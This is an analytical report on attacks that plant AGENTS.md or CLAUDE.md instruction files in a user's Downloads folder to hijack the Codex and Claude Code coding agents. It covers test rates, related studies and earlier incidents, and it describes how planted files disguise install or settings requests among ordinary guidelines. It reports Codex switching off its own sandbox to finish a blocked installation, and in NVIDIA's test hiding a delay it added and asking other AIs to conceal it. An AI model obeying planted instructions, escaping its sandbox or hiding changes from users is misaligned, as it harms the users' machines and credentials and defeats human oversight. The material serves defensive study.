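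A planted AGENTS.md that the software loads at the start therefore reaches the model in the user's role, even if the user has never seen it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* warns researchers about a milder version of this problem. Two other coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, put some of their own text into user messages, so researchers who rely on the role to identify who wrote something might attribute the software's words to the user.

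Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight agents give instruction files in *Harness-IF*. In a small experiment, they placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's instructions and recorded which rule the agent followed. They balanced the placement so that a preference for one rule would not distort the result. Across nine models, rules in project files, users' requests and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) generally prevailed over rules in tool and skill descriptions. The experiment covered only four conflicts, so it supports this broad pattern better than any exact ranking of the sources.

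A high rank does not guarantee obedience. In their main test, Huang and colleagues spread ordinary working rules over all these places and found that twelve models followed between 72 and 86 per cent of them. The models followed 66 to 79 per cent of the rules that went against what they would otherwise have done. But agents can also rely on an instruction file too much. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an innocent case, in which the agent follows an out-of-date file instead of the code itself.

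Some researchers and commentators treat the ranking as a central defence against injected instructions. Vaughan (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, calls it the assumption on which every coding agent's security rests, and discusses Kariyappa and Suh's study of cases where reasoning models fail to respect it. But even a model that respected the ranking perfectly might not be safe from a planted instruction file.

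An agent obeys an instruction file partly because it gives the file's instructions the same rank as the user's. Rank also matters only when instructions conflict, and the planted file's instructions didn't need to conflict with the user's. Suppose the user asks Codex to convert a spreadsheet, and the file contains an instruction to set up some tools first. Codex can do both. The user could overrule the file by forbidding the installation, but has no reason to do so without knowing about the file. The model would have to recognise the instruction itself as suspicious.

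### Why dull guidelines help

Markovic reports that a short request to install a package fails, but gives no figures. The published accounts do not separate the effect of the planted file's length from that of its tone.

Tone probably matters more than length. Anthropic advises developers to keep a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because models follow long files less reliably. If that also holds for Codex, the padding in the planted file should have made it slightly less likely to follow each instruction. Any benefit of the padding to the attacker would then have to come from making the request look legitimate.

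A model has little besides the surrounding text to help it judge an instruction to install a package. Agents install unfamiliar packages all the time, and a package's name is not a reliable guide to what it does. An install instruction alone in a file stands out because nothing explains it. Among pages of advice on testing and code style, the same instruction looks like an ordinary setup step, as most such instructions are. The attacker writes both the instruction and the advice that makes it look normal. The model could investigate the package first, but a developer who has written ordinary guidelines would not normally expect it to.

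Forever Security's test file for Claude Code also relied on an ordinary explanation. It presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network, a change an employer could plausibly ask its developers to make.

Guidance can be harmful without requesting a suspicious action. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes an experiment with instruction files that read like advice on software design. According to the files, only the part of a program that admits data should check it, and the other parts should trust what they receive. The files avoid words such as "security" and "attack", and many programmers would find the advice reasonable. But the researchers wrote each file to match a known type of security weakness, and gave agents tasks in which following the advice could lead them to leave out a necessary check.

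### The study of README files

The most detailed published measurements of this kind of disguise come from *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of README files, which introduce a software project and usually explain how to install it. The researchers collected 500 READMEs from open-source projects in five programming languages. In the set-up section of each, they added an instruction that, if followed, would send a private file from the user's computer to an outside server. One person inserted the text and two others checked that it looked plausible.

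The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent had to install software by following the README. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server, which happened in up to 85 per cent of cases.

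Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that direct orders worked best, succeeding about 84 per cent of the time. Requests phrased as teamwork or company policy worked less well, and suggestions did worst because the agent tended to treat them as optional and skip them. An attacker therefore gains from placing a request in ordinary surroundings, but not from the mild tone the planted file used.

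The instruction's position in the README and its share of the text made little difference. This is consistent with the planted file, which had one harmful section near the end. Moving the instruction to a linked page helped the attacker. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 91 per cent for instructions two links away, which is higher than the paper's headline figure. The rate fell when the instruction was more than two links away.

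In a smaller test with seven attempts for each method, the agent uploaded the private file to an online document service six times when the instruction was in the README itself, but emailed it only once. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate email with risk, but not other file transfers that leak the same data. If the model's caution depends on how familiar a type of danger is, it may show little caution about a routine action such as installing a package.

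The researchers also tested four other models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a simulation. The models called a function that would have leaked data in 46 to 79 per cent of cases. These figures are not comparable with the 85 per cent, because no data had to leave a real computer. In a separate check of other agents, OpenDevin found the right file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

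Three rule-based scanners flagged at least 90 per cent of the altered READMEs, but also 70 to 90 per cent of the harmless ones, because installation guides are full of commands and file paths. A scanner made to find prompt injection flagged 30 per cent of each, so it could not tell them apart.

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models are not reliable detectors either, though some of their figures are more encouraging. They asked six models whether each README was safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 caught 90 per cent of the files that contained the harmful instruction and raised no false alarms, but they missed most of the instructions on linked pages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent in the main tests, caught only 30 per cent even when the instruction was in the README. The planted file contained its request directly, so a separate model that checked the file before the agent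 loaded it might have had a fair chance of catching it, although a request to install a package is less blatant than one to send away private data.

### How far the README results apply

The agent in the study read a README rather than an instruction file. Its task was to follow the README, so the user had in effect told it to obey. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which includes similar test tasks, uses the term "instruction-source confusion" for the mistake of treating text planted in such documents as legitimate commands. An agent loads an instruction file such as AGENTS.md without being asked and gives it priority over files it opens later. A planted instruction file might therefore succeed at least as often as a planted README instruction, but Kao and colleagues did not test this.

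The 85 per cent figure also doesn't predict what a current agent would do. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more than a year and a half old when Forever Security published its report, and companies have worked on the problem since the model's release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, for example, reports improved resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model directly rather than through a document. The study behind the 85 per cent figure also measured leaks of private files, whereas the instructions in the planted file concerned a package and a change of settings. Forever Security's own tests are better evidence of how current agents respond to that kind of instruction.

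The study's findings about people apply more readily to instruction files, because a person reads them in much the same way as a README. Fifteen participants from a European university, most of them in technical fields, each reviewed three altered READMEs, and none identified the harmful instruction. Participants reported nothing abnormal in about half of the 45 reviews, and in most of the others they complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing.

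Kao and colleagues asked the participants to improve the documents' clarity rather than look for an attack, so that the result would reflect how people normally read. A security specialist on the alert might have done better. But a developer who glances through an AGENTS.md before starting work is not usually looking for an attack either, and Forever Security's case for trusting a project folder depends on this developer having checked the file.

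## What Codex and Claude Code did in the tests

Forever Security's product stopped the customer's agent before it could install function-color, so Weizman and Samet couldn't tell from the incident what the planted file would have done. To find out, they tried the file on Codex, its intended target. They then wrote a test file for Claude Code because, as Markovic reports, they wanted to know whether the problem went beyond one product.

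### The planted file on Codex

For the Codex experiment, the researchers used the AGENTS.md from the customer's computer, not an imitation. They worked in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Malware there should not be able to reach the real computer's files, and the researchers can delete the virtual machine afterwards.

The demonstration began with a visit to a web page that saved the file to Downloads. The user then had to open Codex in that folder and give it a task. According to Markovic, any task would work. This helps the attacker, who can't know what the user will ask for.

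Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package that the file named. In more than 90 per cent of attempts, it ran the attacker's program or a substitute for it. Most attempts used a substitute that only opened a calculator. Security researchers have long used the calculator this way because its window makes a success easy to see and it does no damage. An attacker who can make a computer open a calculator can usually make it open other programs too.

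The researchers tested the real package only once. Codex fetched and ran it as the planted file directed, which confirmed that the attack could work with real malware and not only with a calculator. One test isn't enough to tell how often it would work.

Markovic quotes the researchers as writing that "Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts", but most of those attempts involved no malware. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* ties the figure to the calculator, which is the safer reading. The rate measures how often Codex followed the planted instructions, which would not necessarily have infected the computer, especially a Mac.

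Forever Security also stresses that the attacker's own file ran the whole attack, without any substitute from the firm. That can only describe the run with the real package. Using a harmless substitute in the other runs may have affected the model's decisions a little, because Codex could have looked up function-color and found the warnings that appeared from 30 September onwards, but the substitute would have had none. The one run with the real package still succeeded, so the warnings, if they were already public, did not prevent the attack that time.

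### Who decided to leave the sandbox

OpenAI says Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default. But the planted file's instructions conflicted with the sandbox's limits on changing files and using the network, because Codex's personal settings are outside the Downloads folder and the package was on the internet.

The sandbox blocked network access, so Codex started the installation outside it. Reports differ on whether the planted file contained instructions to do this. Marc David writes that it contained instructions for Codex to start a second session with its protections switched off. Cornelißen describes the second session as Codex's response to the blocked connection, and quotes Forever Security as calling the option that switched off the protections "a flag the model wrote itself".

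The quotation is in the firm's own words, so it is better evidence than a paraphrase. The model probably chose to switch off the protections. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, since the file's instructions could have called for a second session without specifying how much freedom to give it.

If the file had asked Codex to drop its protections, a person or a scanner could have looked for that request. A model could also learn to refuse it, because ordinary guidelines rarely need it. But if the model chose this step itself, the file only had to give it a goal. Codex then treated the blocked connection much as it would a failing test, as a problem to solve so it could finish the task. The attacker benefited from the same persistence that users value in coding agents.

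The sandbox blocked the connection, but Codex started a process that the sandbox did not cover, a step that would normally need the user's consent. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises new users to keep sandbox and approval settings tight and to loosen them only for trusted projects or specific tasks.

The 90 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up Codex and how they answered any approval prompts. A suspicious user could have stopped the attack by refusing consent, but only if Codex asked for it. Cornelißen and the VPNLab.io article both report the rate without the approval settings.

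### Why the settings change lasts

If a user closes Codex in Downloads and opens it in another project, the settings change still applies, even though the planted file stays in Downloads.

Codex has settings at several levels. OpenAI recommends that users keep their personal defaults in one file, which applies to all their work, and put anything specific to a project in that project's settings. Users can also change a setting for a single session by adding an option to the command that starts Codex. The planted file targeted the personal defaults, so according to Markovic, every later Codex session on the computer runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens.

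Suppose a developer asks Codex to tidy up their Downloads folder on Monday. Codex follows the planted file and finishes tidying the folder. On Thursday the developer opens Codex in their employer's payments project, which has a reviewed instruction file and has never contained anything from Downloads. Codex reads the personal settings as it starts and runs the attacker's command. If the command starts malware, the malware may be able to read the payments code and any passwords stored with it.

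The change can also affect other versions of Codex. OpenAI notes that the command-line tool, the extension for code editors and the desktop app share the same layers of settings. A change to the settings on a laptop presumably doesn't affect Codex when it works in the cloud, where it runs in an isolated environment with a copy of the project.

The attack misused a Codex feature that automatically starts small helper programs, which connect Codex to outside tools such as a database or a bug tracker. The feature is meant to save developers from having to ask for a connection again each day after they have set it up.

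This automatic start removes the attacker's main uncertainty. The first time, the model has to read the planted file and act on it, and in the tests it sometimes didn't. Once the entry is in the settings, the software starts the helper without involving the model. Whether the folder is trusted no longer matters either, because personal settings apply everywhere and are assumed to be the user's own work.

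Deleting the planted file does not undo the change. The effect of a leftover entry depends on what its command fetches. An entry that points to function-color would now get npm's placeholder instead of the malicious package, unless the computer still has the old one.

### The test file for Claude Code

The second experiment used a CLAUDE.md that Weizman and Samet wrote themselves, inspired by the attacker's file. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* notes that nobody found this file on a customer's computer. The experiment is evidence that such an attack can work on Claude Code, but not that anyone outside the firm has tried it.

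The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex. The attack that finally worked was very different from the one on Codex, which suggests that they had tried similar attacks without success. They used their test file to ask Claude Code to save a small settings change, rather than to ask for a package. The change would send Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic.

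The file presented this server as the company's internal gateway. Some companies use such gateways to route all employees' AI model requests through their own server, so they can keep records, control spending or stop confidential data from leaving. Claude Code has a legitimate setting for this, and the file's request involved no unfamiliar software. This may be why it worked where other attempts failed, though the researchers' press remarks include no test of that explanation.

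Claude Code normally asks a person to approve this kind of change and often refuses changes that look wrong, according to Markovic. In the tests, it still made the change about half the time.

The change to Claude Code was narrower than the one to Codex. Cornelißen reports that it went into the settings of the local project, which in this attack is the Downloads folder. It should therefore redirect later Claude Code sessions in Downloads but not in the user's other projects. This narrower reach gives limited protection, because a single redirected request is enough to expose the login token, which is not tied to any folder.

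### What a stolen token permits

Claude Code sends a login token with each request, and normally only Anthropic receives it. The connection is encrypted, so no one in between can read the token, but the server that receives the request can. After the settings change, Claude Code sent its requests to the researchers' server.

Weizman and Samet then used the captured token on Anthropic's real service. Cornelißen reports that the service treated them as the user. They had not needed the user's password or any malicious code.

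A thief with such a token could send requests to Claude from another computer, using up the victim's allowance or running up charges on their account. Nothing more would have to happen on the victim's machine, so malware detection software there might find nothing. The thief would have access until the token expired or somebody cancelled it.

Forever Security calls this an account takeover. The researchers showed that the service would respond to them as if they were the user, but the reported test did not extend to changing the password or locking the owner out. Such access is still serious for someone whose employer pays for the account.

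The redirected requests would also expose the user's work, which for some victims would be a greater loss than the token. The requests contain the model's input, including the user's question, passages from files and the results of commands. If a lawyer asked for a summary of a contract, the text of the contract would go to the false server along with the token.

### How a false server can steer a session

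Claude Code runs on the user's computer and relies on the server that receives its requests to choose each step, such as opening a file or running a command. If that server belongs to an attacker, the attacker chooses those steps.

Suppose the user returns to Downloads the next day and asks Claude Code to rename some holiday photos. The request goes to the false server, which can reply with a command unrelated to the photos. To the software on the user's computer, this command looks like any other the model might have chosen. Both Cornelißen and the VPNLab.io article describe this as a way for the attacker to run commands on the user's machine, and Cornelißen adds that some can run with the sandbox switched off.

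At this stage, Anthropic's training of the model no longer helps. On the first day, Claude read the test file and could have refused the change, as it did in many of the tests. On the second day, Claude may never see the user's request and so have no chance to object. Protection then has to come from controls on the computer, such as approval prompts and security software.

The settings change can therefore lead to the same kind of harm as the attack on Codex, but in more steps. It starts with a changed address rather than a malicious program, and can end with an attacker running commands. In the usual version, the user must first start another session in the same folder, which gives them some time to notice the change.

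### What "about half" counts

Press accounts of the Claude Code experiment agree on a figure of about 50 per cent but differ on what it measures. Cornelißen and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* apply it to the settings change, while Marc David applies it to leaked login tokens. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* gives it as the share of tests in which the attacker's commands ran on the computer.

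Markovic quotes the researchers as writing that Claude "followed through on this about 50% of the time". "This" most likely means the settings change, because the quote comes directly after a description of the request to save the new setting. Marc David's reading gives almost the same result in practice, because once the new address is in use, the next request delivers the token.

The VPNLab.io article's reading may come from treating the attack as a single chain, in which Claude Code saves the settings change, the user starts a new session and the false server sends its commands. If the last two steps always worked, code execution would also reach about half, but none of these accounts gives a separate success rate for them. Code execution by this route can't succeed more often than the settings change it depends on, so about half is best taken as its upper limit.

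Cornelißen and the VPNLab.io article both report that in about a fifth of cases, the researchers got code to run within the same session, without waiting for the user to come back. The VPNLab.io article adds that they did this through a subagent, a helper agent that Claude Code can start to handle part of a task. Both articles seem to present this figure, like the figure of a half, as a share of all the tests. If it were a share of only the successful settings changes, the overall rate would be closer to a tenth.

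The same-session version gives the user much less chance to recover. When the commands are due to run in the next session, a user who notices an odd server address an hour later can still prevent them, though the token may already have been stolen. In the same-session version, the commands have already run by then.

### Why the two rates do not rank the agents

The 90 per cent figure for Codex and the 50 per cent figure for Claude Code measure different outcomes, so they don't show that Codex is almost twice as easy to hijack. Codex's figure is the share of attempts in which a program ran, while Claude Code's is most likely the share in which the agent saved a setting. Claude Code's closest match to the Codex figure is its one-fifth rate for code execution in the same session, which would make the gap look wider.

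That comparison would also be unfair, because the agents received different files. An unknown attacker wrote the planted file specifically for Codex and may have discarded earlier versions that worked less well. The researchers wrote the other file after finding Claude Code harder to fool, and the 50 per cent figure covers only the approach that worked. Including their failed approaches would lower the rate, while a more persuasive file might have raised it. Each figure depends on the skill of whoever wrote the file as well as on the agent.

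The approval steps differed too. Cornelißen credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the attack in half of the tests. Markovic also mentions refusals by Claude Code itself, which protect even an inattentive user, whereas the prompt protects only someone who reads it and says no. A researcher answering the prompt in an experiment knows what the file is for, but an ordinary user might approve the change out of habit or have left such decisions to Claude Code's auto mode.

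The computer and its configuration can also affect the outcome. NCC Group, a security consultancy, examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in a white paper. It found that some coding agents do not turn on a sandbox by default, that sandboxes work differently across operating systems, and that the interaction between sandbox modes and permissions makes it harder to understand what an agent may do. The same product could therefore give different results on a Mac and on Windows. Codex users can also choose the model and how long it reasons, so a rate measured with one combination may not hold for another.

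A proper comparison would give both agents the same goal and the same harmless payload, on the same kind of computer, with equally strict approval settings. The testers would also have to spend similar effort adapting the file to each agent, because a file written for one may not suit the other.

The researchers' remark that Claude Code was much harder to fool is better evidence of how the two agents compare than the two percentages are. They had tried to mislead both agents, and they had some reason to play down any difference, since Forever Security argues that the attack exploits how agents work in general rather than a bug in one product. The version of Claude Code they tested therefore probably resisted this kind of file better than Codex did, but the remark doesn't show how much better.

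## How many people are exposed, and how good the figures are

### What has to happen before anyone is harmed

In the tests, Weizman and Samet made sure that the file reached the Downloads folder and that somebody then opened an agent there. Their success rates therefore describe only the last part of the attack. Outside a laboratory, six things have to happen before a user comes to harm:

1. An instruction file arrives in Downloads under a name that the agent looks for.
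2. Nobody deletes, moves or renames it.
3. The user starts a coding agent in Downloads.
4. The agent accepts Downloads as a trusted folder.
5. The model follows the file's instructions.
6. No safeguard, such as an approval prompt, the sandbox or security software, stops it.

Everything on this list happened on the customer's computer except the last item, which Forever Security's product prevented by blocking the package. Claude Code can also load a planted file when the user starts it in certain other folders.

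Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people visit a page that saves a file written for Codex. If 500 of them use Codex, 50 of those later start it in Downloads while the file is still there, and the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, there will be 45 victims. That is fewer than one visitor in 200, but the other 9,955 cost the attacker almost nothing, and 45 developers' computers could be worth a lot. Halving either the number of people who start Codex in Downloads or the success rate would halve the number of victims.

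### Whether anyone has to make a mistake

Forever Security writes in a summary for security leaders that "Nobody has to click anything or make a mistake for this to work". This is nearly true of how the file arrives in browsers that save downloads without asking. The firm's own demonstration did involve a click, because the download began when the visitor clicked away from the page, but the visitor had not agreed to a download.

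The user still has to start an agent in Downloads. According to David, Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to organise the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic advise users to run agents from a project's folder, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, so someone who asks Codex to sort their downloads is ignoring that advice. But it seems harsh to call this a mistake, because both uses are sensible and few users would have seen a security risk in them before 22 October.

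Approving a settings change without understanding it comes closer to one, and Cornelißen warns that people who automatically approve everything lose the protection of the approval prompt.

Forever Security's claim works best as a comparison with phishing. A phisher has to fool a person into opening a file or typing a password, whereas here the criminal has to fool the model, and the user can behave normally throughout. The claim is misleading if readers conclude that visiting a web page is enough. Batista (2026), in *Arquivos em Downloads enganam Codex e Claude Code e podem roubar credenciais*, rejects that conclusion because the risk depends on the agent's permissions, the folders it reads and the circumstances in which it runs.

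### What the usage figures count

People are exposed only if they start an agent in Downloads, which probably rules out most of them. The only published figures on how common this is come from Forever Security, which collected them through monitoring software on its customers' computers. This is better than a survey in one respect, because few people could say how often they had started an agent in a particular folder.

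According to the firm's technical summary, about half of its customers, which are companies, run a coding agent inside Downloads. A company with hundreds of developers presumably counts if just one of them has done so. If there were ten companies with 100 agent users each, and five of the companies counted, then anywhere from 5 to 500 of the 1,000 users (0.5 to 50 per cent) could have started an agent in Downloads.

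The summary for security leaders gives the figure without mentioning Downloads: "In the companies we measured, half had employees running these assistants". Read literally, this means that no one uses a coding agent at the other half, which would be odd for customers of a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents. Both versions could be true only if nearly every company that uses agents has someone who runs one in Downloads. More likely, the figure counts only companies where someone does so, and the summary left out that detail.

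The omission matters because the same sentence claims that "every one of those people who uses a browser is exposed". A developer who starts Codex only in project folders would not load a file from Downloads, whichever browser they use. An executive who read only this summary could conclude that all the programmers were at risk, when the technical figure might refer to one employee.

The company-level figure can't be converted into a share of users, but it is still useful to a company's security team. An attacker needs only one employee to start an agent in the wrong place, and the figure suggests that many companies have such an employee.

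Forever Security also reports that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. This figure counts sessions, so someone who runs thirty a day counts thirty times as much as someone who runs one. It includes sessions in any folder, and it doesn't distinguish agents that visit unfamiliar websites from those that open a browser to check a page the user is building. People can also receive the file while browsing themselves. The figure is therefore a better guide to how often a file may arrive with nobody watching than to how many people could receive one.

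The VPNLab.io article also reports that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions in Downloads on customers' machines. It doesn't give the period, the number of users or the total number of sessions. A count that size could come from anything between one person starting five sessions every working day for a year and 1,300 people starting one each. The article gives no equivalent figure for Codex, the agent that the planted file targeted.

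The half and the quarter can't be multiplied to estimate that an eighth of users are at risk, because one is a share of companies and the other is a share of sessions. The two habits may also be correlated, since someone who uses agents for everything is more likely both to let one browse and to let one tidy their downloads.

Forever Security's customers are unlikely to be typical either. A company that pays to monitor AI agents probably has more of them than most, so the share among all companies is probably lower. Neither summary gives the number of customers, and half of twelve companies would be much weaker evidence than half of a thousand.

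A better measure of exposure would be the share of agent users who start an agent in Downloads each month, broken down by agent and browser. Nobody seems to have published that figure.

### How precise the test rates are

Markovic, Cornelißen and the VPNLab.io article all report the test results as percentages without the number of attempts. With only a handful of attempts, the measured rate could be far from the true one by chance. If at least one Codex attempt failed, the reported rate of above 90 per cent requires at least eleven attempts, since nine successes out of ten is exactly 90 per cent and ten out of eleven is just under 91.

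Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. To build one at the 95 per cent level, they go through the possible true rates and keep each one for which the observed number of successes is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number. (The standard deviation measures how much results typically vary by chance.)

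Suppose the researchers had made ten attempts and nine had succeeded. These numbers are invented, as are those in every row of the table below except the last. If the true rate were 60 per cent, ten attempts would produce six successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.55. Nine successes is 1.94 standard deviations above six, so 60 per cent is just inside the range. If the true rate were 50 per cent, nine successes would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected five, so 50 per cent is outside it. The same method gives an upper limit of about 98 per cent.

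| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- |
| 9 successes in 10 (invented) | roughly 60% to 98% |
| 90 successes in 100 (invented) | roughly 83% to 94% |
| 5 successes in 10 (invented) | roughly 24% to 76% |
| 50 successes in 100 (invented) | roughly 40% to 60% |
| 1 success in 1 (the real package on Codex) | roughly 21% to 100% |

With ten attempts on each agent, the ranges for a Codex rate of 90 per cent and a Claude Code rate of 50 per cent would overlap, and chance could explain the gap. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if there were a hundred attempts on each. The last row uses the only sample size that Forever Security disclosed, and its single success is compatible with almost any rate.

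The exact rate hardly matters to a user deciding whether to worry, because an attack that worked 60 per cent of the time would be alarming enough. The intervals also account only for chance variation, not for differences between versions or settings.

### Who has checked the claims

Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and the page with its research includes a form for requesting a product demo. The firm maintains that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, which suits its business because customers would then have to protect themselves. It ends its summary for security leaders by calling the risk "yours to manage".

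The firm's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, not to dismiss them. Security companies find many real attacks because they have software on customers' computers, and a firm caught inventing one would lose its customers' trust. The firm also disclosed facts that weaken its story, including that it ran the real package only once and found Claude Code much harder to fool. Its commercial interest shows more in the wording, which is broadest in the summary written for the people who approve security budgets.

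Other people have checked some of its claims:

| Claim | Published check by someone else |
| --- | --- |
| function-color is malicious | CloudSEK and Checkmarx documented it |
| npm has removed the malicious package | David looked it up in the registry |
| A web page can save an AGENTS.md to Downloads without asking | BleepingComputer received one from the firm's demonstration page |
| Codex reads an AGENTS.md in its starting folder | OpenAI's documentation agrees |
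| An agent followed a planted file on a customer's computer | None |
| Codex and Claude Code complied at the reported rates | None |
| Half of customers run agents in Downloads | None; David was unable to check it |

The outside checks make the attack credible, since each part of it exists and works roughly as the firm describes. But they don't cover the firm's most important new claims, which are that someone has used the attack, that it usually succeeds and that many companies are vulnerable to it. The amount of press coverage doesn't change this. The VPNLab.io article, for instance, lists only two sources, Forever Security's post and BleepingComputer's report on it.

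The success rates would be the easiest of these claims to verify, because another laboratory could repeat the tests if Forever Security shared its files and settings. Other companies that monitor agents could publish usage figures for their own customers. The incident is harder to confirm while the customer remains anonymous.

### Whether there are other victims

The public record still contains only one case. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, published on 4 November, almost two weeks after the firm's announcement, describes a single customer's computer. Google Cloud reports a related malicious file that an analyst at the security firm Mandiant verified, but it was a code editor's settings file in a "coding-challenge" project, not an instruction file in Downloads.

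In that one case, the firm's software stopped the installation, so no computer is publicly known to have been infected through a planted file in Downloads. But the summary for security leaders describes the risk as "happening now".

Forever Security did not mention any further cases, which is some evidence that such files are rare. Its software was monitoring companies where people did start agents in Downloads, and a second case would have made its report much stronger. Function-color had at most 3,348 downloads by early October, which is a rough upper limit on the number that planted files had caused by then, and the true number could be one or none.

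Neither argument rules out other victims. A file that named a package not yet known to be malicious, or that only changed where an agent sends its requests, might not have set off an alert. Users would also have little reason to report an infection, because they may never have seen the file and would probably blame a stolen password or a strange charge on something else.

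## Earlier attacks through text that agents read

Forever Security describes what it found on its customer's computer as "a new kind of attack the industry had not documented". Months earlier, researchers had demonstrated attacks through hostile instruction files and criminals had tried them, so the claim is wrong if it refers to such attacks in general. Placing the file in the Downloads folder, though, had probably not been documented before. The earlier cases also help in judging the firm's test results, because people outside the firm carried them out, in one case on agents at more than a hundred companies.

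### An AGENTS.md written by a software library

The closest early test came from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025, almost sixteen months before Forever Security published its paper. NVIDIA had published its account, *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by 1 May 2026, when Vaughan (2026) discussed it in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*.

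The team wrote a small program that printed a greeting, and rigged a library (a package of ready-made code) that the program depended on. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex built the program in an isolated environment, which ran the library. The library checked that it was running inside Codex, then wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project.

Codex followed the instructions in the new file. It made the program wait five minutes before doing anything and didn't disclose the change. It also added a note in the code asking other AI systems not to mention the delay, and the summary that the developer received omitted the delay. Codex had no internet access during the task, but the attack didn't need any once the library was in place. NVIDIA describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

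OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the risk of an ordinary malicious dependency, and whether the developer would see the delay in the list of changes. NVIDIA replied that checking changes by hand has limits and that attackers can use AI to adapt. On 19 August 2025, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk and said it planned no changes.

NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. A malicious library can already run any code its author chooses, so it can do plenty of damage without an agent. The AGENTS.md file made the attack subtler, because an agent the developer trusted made the harmful change and then hid it.

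OpenAI's reasoning does not apply to the Downloads folder, though. An attacker who puts a text file there has no code running on the computer yet. If the agent obeys the file, the attacker can then run code, which NVIDIA's attacker could do from the start.

Other researchers had warned about AGENTS.md before October 2026. In December 2025, according to Vaughan, the security firm Prompt Security showed that the code editor VS Code adds the file's contents to every request a developer sends to its Copilot assistant. Prompt Security said that the agent treats as policy what a developer reads as documentation. Another firm, Backslash, tested a Codex mode for unattended automated jobs, which has no approval prompt for each command, and found that a hostile AGENTS.md could make Codex give away credentials.

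### Instruction files in real attacks

On 28 February 2026 an attacker tried a hostile CLAUDE.md on a working software project. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous bot. According to its account on the code-sharing site GitHub, it ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Over about ten days it attacked at least seven open-source projects, mostly by exploiting ordinary mistakes in their automation. Several attacks succeeded, and in the worst case the attacker took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

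One project, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review changes that outsiders proposed. The bot proposed a change that replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for Claude Code to add a message to the README, save that edit to the project and post a false approval. The review system loaded the bot's version of the file as trusted guidance.

Claude Code refused and warned the project's maintainers. The bot then tried a subtler version that looked like the project's own review guidelines, and Claude Code refused again. Sharma, whose company sells protection for this kind of automation, says the project had limited Claude Code to a few commands, so it could not have changed any files. It could still post comments, so the false approval might have gone through if Claude Code had followed the instructions.

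Several differences may explain why Claude Code refused both times here, when Forever Security's test file misled it in about half of the tests. Claude Code's task here was to review a proposed change that included the hostile file, and it could see the genuine documentation that the bot had deleted. A planted file in Downloads replaces nothing, so an agent has no earlier version to compare it with. Forever Security's researchers also kept looking for an approach that worked, whereas the bot made only two attempts.

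Malware authors began using instruction files soon afterwards. In May 2026 the security firm Socket discovered a campaign it called TrapDoor, which used more than 34 malicious packages to steal passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign also planted modified CLAUDE.md files and the equivalent files for Cursor, to turn developers' coding assistants against them. The Hacker News (2026) dates the campaign's first activity to 22 May, five months before Forever Security's announcement. The published figures are for packages and versions, so it isn't clear from them how many agents followed the planted instructions.

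TrapDoor is the strongest evidence against the broad version of Forever Security's claim. It was a real criminal campaign that spread through packages on npm and other registries and planted instruction files. But the victim or the victim's agent had to install a package first.

### Malicious files that Google and others found

Some attackers use skills, which are files of instructions that an agent follows to do a particular task, such as preparing a report. People share them in online marketplaces. On 1 February 2026 the researcher Levi found nine malicious skills by a single author on the marketplace ClawdHub. They had about 6,880 downloads in total.

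Google sees many such files because it owns VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), published on 12 May, reported that uploads of skills with risky or malicious instructions had risen steadily since the start of the year, though not all of these were necessarily harmful. One skill directed agents to send passwords and other credentials to an outside server under the pretence of maintenance, and to hide this from the user. It had been active for nearly two months without any security product detecting it.

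The article also covers the editor settings file from the "coding-challenge" project that a Mandiant analyst verified. Someone first uploaded it on 19 March, and security products did not detect it for several days. Google links it to a known group of attackers and says it resembles campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that lure IT workers with technical challenges. Opening the project in an editor was enough to start the attack. The file is a weaker precedent for the Downloads case than the malicious skill is, because the attackers did not need to trick a language model.

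Two other files in Google's collection are closer to Forever Security's experiment on Claude Code. Both were settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to an outside company's server instead of Anthropic's. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra warn that such a server could steal data and send back harmful instructions, much as Forever Security demonstrated five months later.
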